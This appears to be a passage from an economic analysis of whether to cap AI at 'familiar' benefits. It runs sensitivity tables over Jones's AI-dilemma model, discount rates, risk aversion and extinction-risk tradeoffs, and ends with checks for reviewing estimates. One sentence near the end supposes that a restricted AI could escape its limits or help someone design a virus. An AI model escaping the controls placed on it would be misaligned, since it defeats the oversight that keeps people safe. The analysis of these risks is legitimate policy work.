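Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models what one AI company's customers would lose from a delay. The company divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI and research on safety. The regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay under a ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late. The company can meet both conditions by first putting all its computing power into safety research and then following the original development path. This is possible because its computing power quadruples each year. If it starts a year late, an eighth of its computing power will equal half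 of what it had a year earlier, so it can develop AI just as fast with that eighth and put the rest into safety.

Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement. The result also depends on how fast safety research progresses, which nobody knows. By the end of development, safety knowledge has to cut the danger to about one 57th of what it would otherwise be, which takes nearly six halvings. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months when all computing goes to safety research, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

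Gan reports the lost services and the risk separately, which is sensible because they measure different things. But the estimate above can also include the 8 per cent, as a one-time risk taken after a year's wait. Waiting and then taking the radical package is worth about 420 units. A permanent limit is worth far less (350) if long lives count as radical, but more (447) if they count as familiar.

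### Change one assumption at a time

The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time, sorted from the largest effect on either reachable share to the smallest. "Risk" is the largest extra extinction risk worth accepting to escape a permanent limit.

| Change | Share, long lives radical | Share, long lives familiar | Risk, long lives radical | Risk, long lives familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
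| None | 19% | 92% | 24% | 2.5% |
| Add vast futures, valued on the total view | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Count only the average wellbeing of whoever is alive | 41% | 41% | 3% | 3% |
| Gamma 1 | 13% | 42% | 51% | 34% |
| Familiar package cuts mortality to 0.8% | 34% | 92% | 19% | 2.5% |
| Net discount rate 3% | 22% | 80% | 14% | 3.6% |
| Radical package brings lives of 1,400 years | 8% | 96% | 46% | 2.0% |
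| Gamma 1.5 | 19% | 82% | 27% | 6.1% |
| Net discount rate 0% | 12% | 98% | 46% | 1.1% |
| Baseline mortality 0.95% | 13% | 91% | 24% | 2.5% |
| Gamma 3 | 17% | 97% | 22% | 0.8% |
| Familiar growth 5.3% | 22% | 95% | 23% | 1.3% |
| Familiar growth 2.5% | 16% | 88% | 25% | 3.6% |
| Radical growth 30% | 18% | 88% | 25% | 3.6% |
| A year of life worth 11 times consumption, not 6 | 18% | 95% | 23% | 1.4% |

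Where the boundary lies matters more than any other assumption except the total view of vast futures. Moving halved mortality from the radical package to the familiar one raises the share of value reachable within familiar conditions by 73 percentage points, whereas changing the growth forecasts moves it by about four. Economists have worked far more on forecasting growth than on asking which changes to human life people would recognise as good, so anyone with limited time should probably work on the boundary.

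The near-zero shares for vast futures apply only to a permanent limit, since a few decades' delay would barely reduce their value.

If long lives count as radical, gamma has little effect on the share but greatly changes the risk worth taking. Raising gamma from 1 to 3 increases the share from 13 to 17 per cent and reduces the acceptable risk from 51 to 22 per cent. If long lives count as familiar, radical conditions add only income. The share then rises steadily with gamma, because extra income is worth less when gamma is higher.

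It also matters whose gamma the analyst uses. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may make the decision, and that their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. An estimate meant to guide public policy should use the public's attitude to risk instead.

The share depends on the baseline. If medicine would have brought mortality down to 0.95 per cent without AI, the familiar package accounts for less of the improvement, and its share falls from 19 to 13 per cent. The opportunity cost and the acceptable risk stay the same, because people would still choose between the same two futures. The baseline therefore matters less for deciding whether a limit is worthwhile than for estimating the share.

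The discount rates that governments publish usually apply to money. The US government lowered its main rate from 3 to 2 per cent in its 2023 guidance, a change that *Circular A-4* (2025) reviews. The government withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Neither rate should be used in Jones's equation, because it discounts wellbeing and already accounts for extra money mattering less to richer people. With gamma at 2 and growth at 3.5 per cent, discounting wellbeing at 1 per cent implies discounting money at about 8 per cent.

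For wellbeing, *Discounting Disentangled* provides better evidence, because its survey asked experts specifically about the rate of pure time preference. Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes a most common answer of zero, a median of 0.5 per cent and a mean of 1.1 per cent. If the birth rate is 1 per cent a year, the mean answer implies a net rate of about zero. That is much closer to most experts' views than a net rate of 3 per cent, and it raises the acceptable risk to 46 per cent when long lives are classed as radical.

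Growiec and Prettner use another test that makes the effect of discounting easier to see. They ask how late certain extinction would have to come for society to prefer a future with transformative AI to one without it. In the estimate above, the radical package beats the familiar one even if it is certain to kill everyone after 98 years. Many people would refuse that trade for their grandchildren's sake. Anyone who would refuse it either gives the distant future more weight than a net rate of 1 per cent implies or thinks extinction is worse than the loss of the years of life it cuts off.

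### Change two assumptions together

Changing one assumption at a time can hide the combined effect of two. The radical growth rate is near the bottom of the last table, but it matters much more when gamma is 1. Growiec and Prettner expect growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year if machines can do all work, so 30 per cent is a reasonable high case. Each entry gives the share when long lives are counted as radical, then the share when they are counted as familiar.

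| Gamma | Radical growth 5% | Radical growth 10% | Radical growth 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% / 76% | 13% / 42% | 5% / 15% |
| 2 | 20% / 96% | 19% / 92% | 18% / 88% |
| 3 | 18% / 99% | 17% / 97% | 17% / 96% |

If gamma is 2, the answer barely depends on how fast a fully automated economy would grow, but analysts who use a gamma of 1 have to settle that question first. With a gamma of 1, the familiar package can capture anywhere from 15 to 76 per cent of the value, even if long lives count as familiar.

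By contrast, gamma and the discount rate don't magnify each other's effects much. With a net discount rate of 3 per cent, the shares are 16 and 41 per cent at gamma 1, and 21 and 90 per cent at gamma 3. These are fairly close to the results with a 1 per cent rate.

### What Jones's model leaves out

Jones assumes that everyone has the average income and faces the same risk of death. If the radical package reached only half the population and left everyone else at the baseline, it would be worth about 391 units instead of 458. If long lives count as radical, this limited reach would double the familiar package's share to 37 per cent, assuming the familiar package reached everyone, and lower the acceptable risk from 24 to 11 per cent. Growiec and Prettner also describe a view on which only the worst-off person counts. On that view, a radical package that left anyone at the baseline would be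 worse than a familiar package that helped everyone.

How the model treats population matters even more. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tests other ways of valuing the extra people whom lower mortality adds to Jones's total. In Jones's original model, a 30 per cent risk of extinction is acceptable for an AI that brings infinite consumption and halves mortality. If the AI still brings infinite consumption but raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year instead of halving mortality, the acceptable risk is 52 per cent. It falls to 36 per cent if each doubling of the population adds the same value, and to 8 per cent if extra people add value even more slowly.

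Someone who cares only about people now alive can still use Jones's equation. Setting births to zero and discounting at 1 per cent a year gives exactly the same totals, so the central result doesn't depend on valuing extra people, though it does depend on valuing longer lives. A view that counts only average wellbeing at each moment gives longer lives no value, because an extra year of life doesn't make the years around it better. This is why both shares for that view are 41 per cent in the table. Its failure to value longer lives is also a good reason to doubt it.

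Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though he notes that many people consider extinction worse. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for this view, since a population can recover from separate deaths by having children but cannot recover from extinction. If extinction is twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the acceptable risk halves, from 24 to 12 per cent in the scenario with radically longer lives.

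Finally, the model includes only two options, taking the risk or avoiding it, but society could also pay to reduce it. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from what people already pay for safety. At the usual value of a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones tries, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. If such spending cut the risk of the radical package from 30 to 10 per cent, a permanent limit would no longer be worthwhile if long lives are classed as radical.

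### How to check someone else's estimate

In the calculations above, the reachable share ranges from near zero to 99 per cent, and much of that range comes from moral choices that better data won't settle. A single figure probably obscures those choices, so a useful estimate gives at least two shares, one on each side of the most disputed boundary, and explains why they differ.

A reviewer should next look for a list of what counts as familiar. If there is none, the reviewer can ask for the estimate to be recalculated with the largest disputed benefit moved to the other package. If the estimate changes a lot, it mostly reflects a judgement about which package that benefit belongs in.

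An average across moral views needs a different test, in which the analyst removes each view in turn and recalculates. Suppose an analyst gives 99 per cent weight to the estimate above, with long lives counted as radical, and 1 per cent to a view on which the radical package is worth a million units. The averaged share is about 0.2 per cent. Without the 1 per cent view it is 19 per cent, so that view almost entirely determines the average. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests working out what each view implies separately, then treating each view like a caucus in a "moral parliament" where no single view decides everything. The separate results are worth publishing even if the analyst also combines them.

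A small choice about units can determine the result, so it is also worth checking what value of life the utility function implies. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much extinction risk society should accept for 30 per cent growth with no gain in health. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, they get 45 per cent at gamma 1, 0.28 per cent at gamma 1.5 and about 0.001 per cent at gamma 2. Jones gets 4.9 per cent at gamma 2 for growth of only 10 per cent. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which they give life no value, as if that level were a dollar a year. At gamma 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption. Jones puts it at 6 times, based on what people pay to avoid danger, so his results are much more credible at the higher values of gamma.

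The last check is whether the estimate assumes that restricted AI carries no risk. Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over from humans, though they acknowledge that this leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. An AI confined to familiar outcomes could still help someone design a virus, or could escape its limits. Suppose restricted AI carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction and unrestricted AI a 25 per cent risk. If the reviewer leaves out the 5 per cent, the limit seems worthwhile, because the familiar package is worth 349.9 and unrestricted AI is worth 75 per cent of 458.0, or 343.5. Including it lowers the value of the familiar package to 332.4, and the limit is no longer worthwhile. If the risk from restricted AI were above about 7 per cent, the familiar package would be worse than no AI gains at all.
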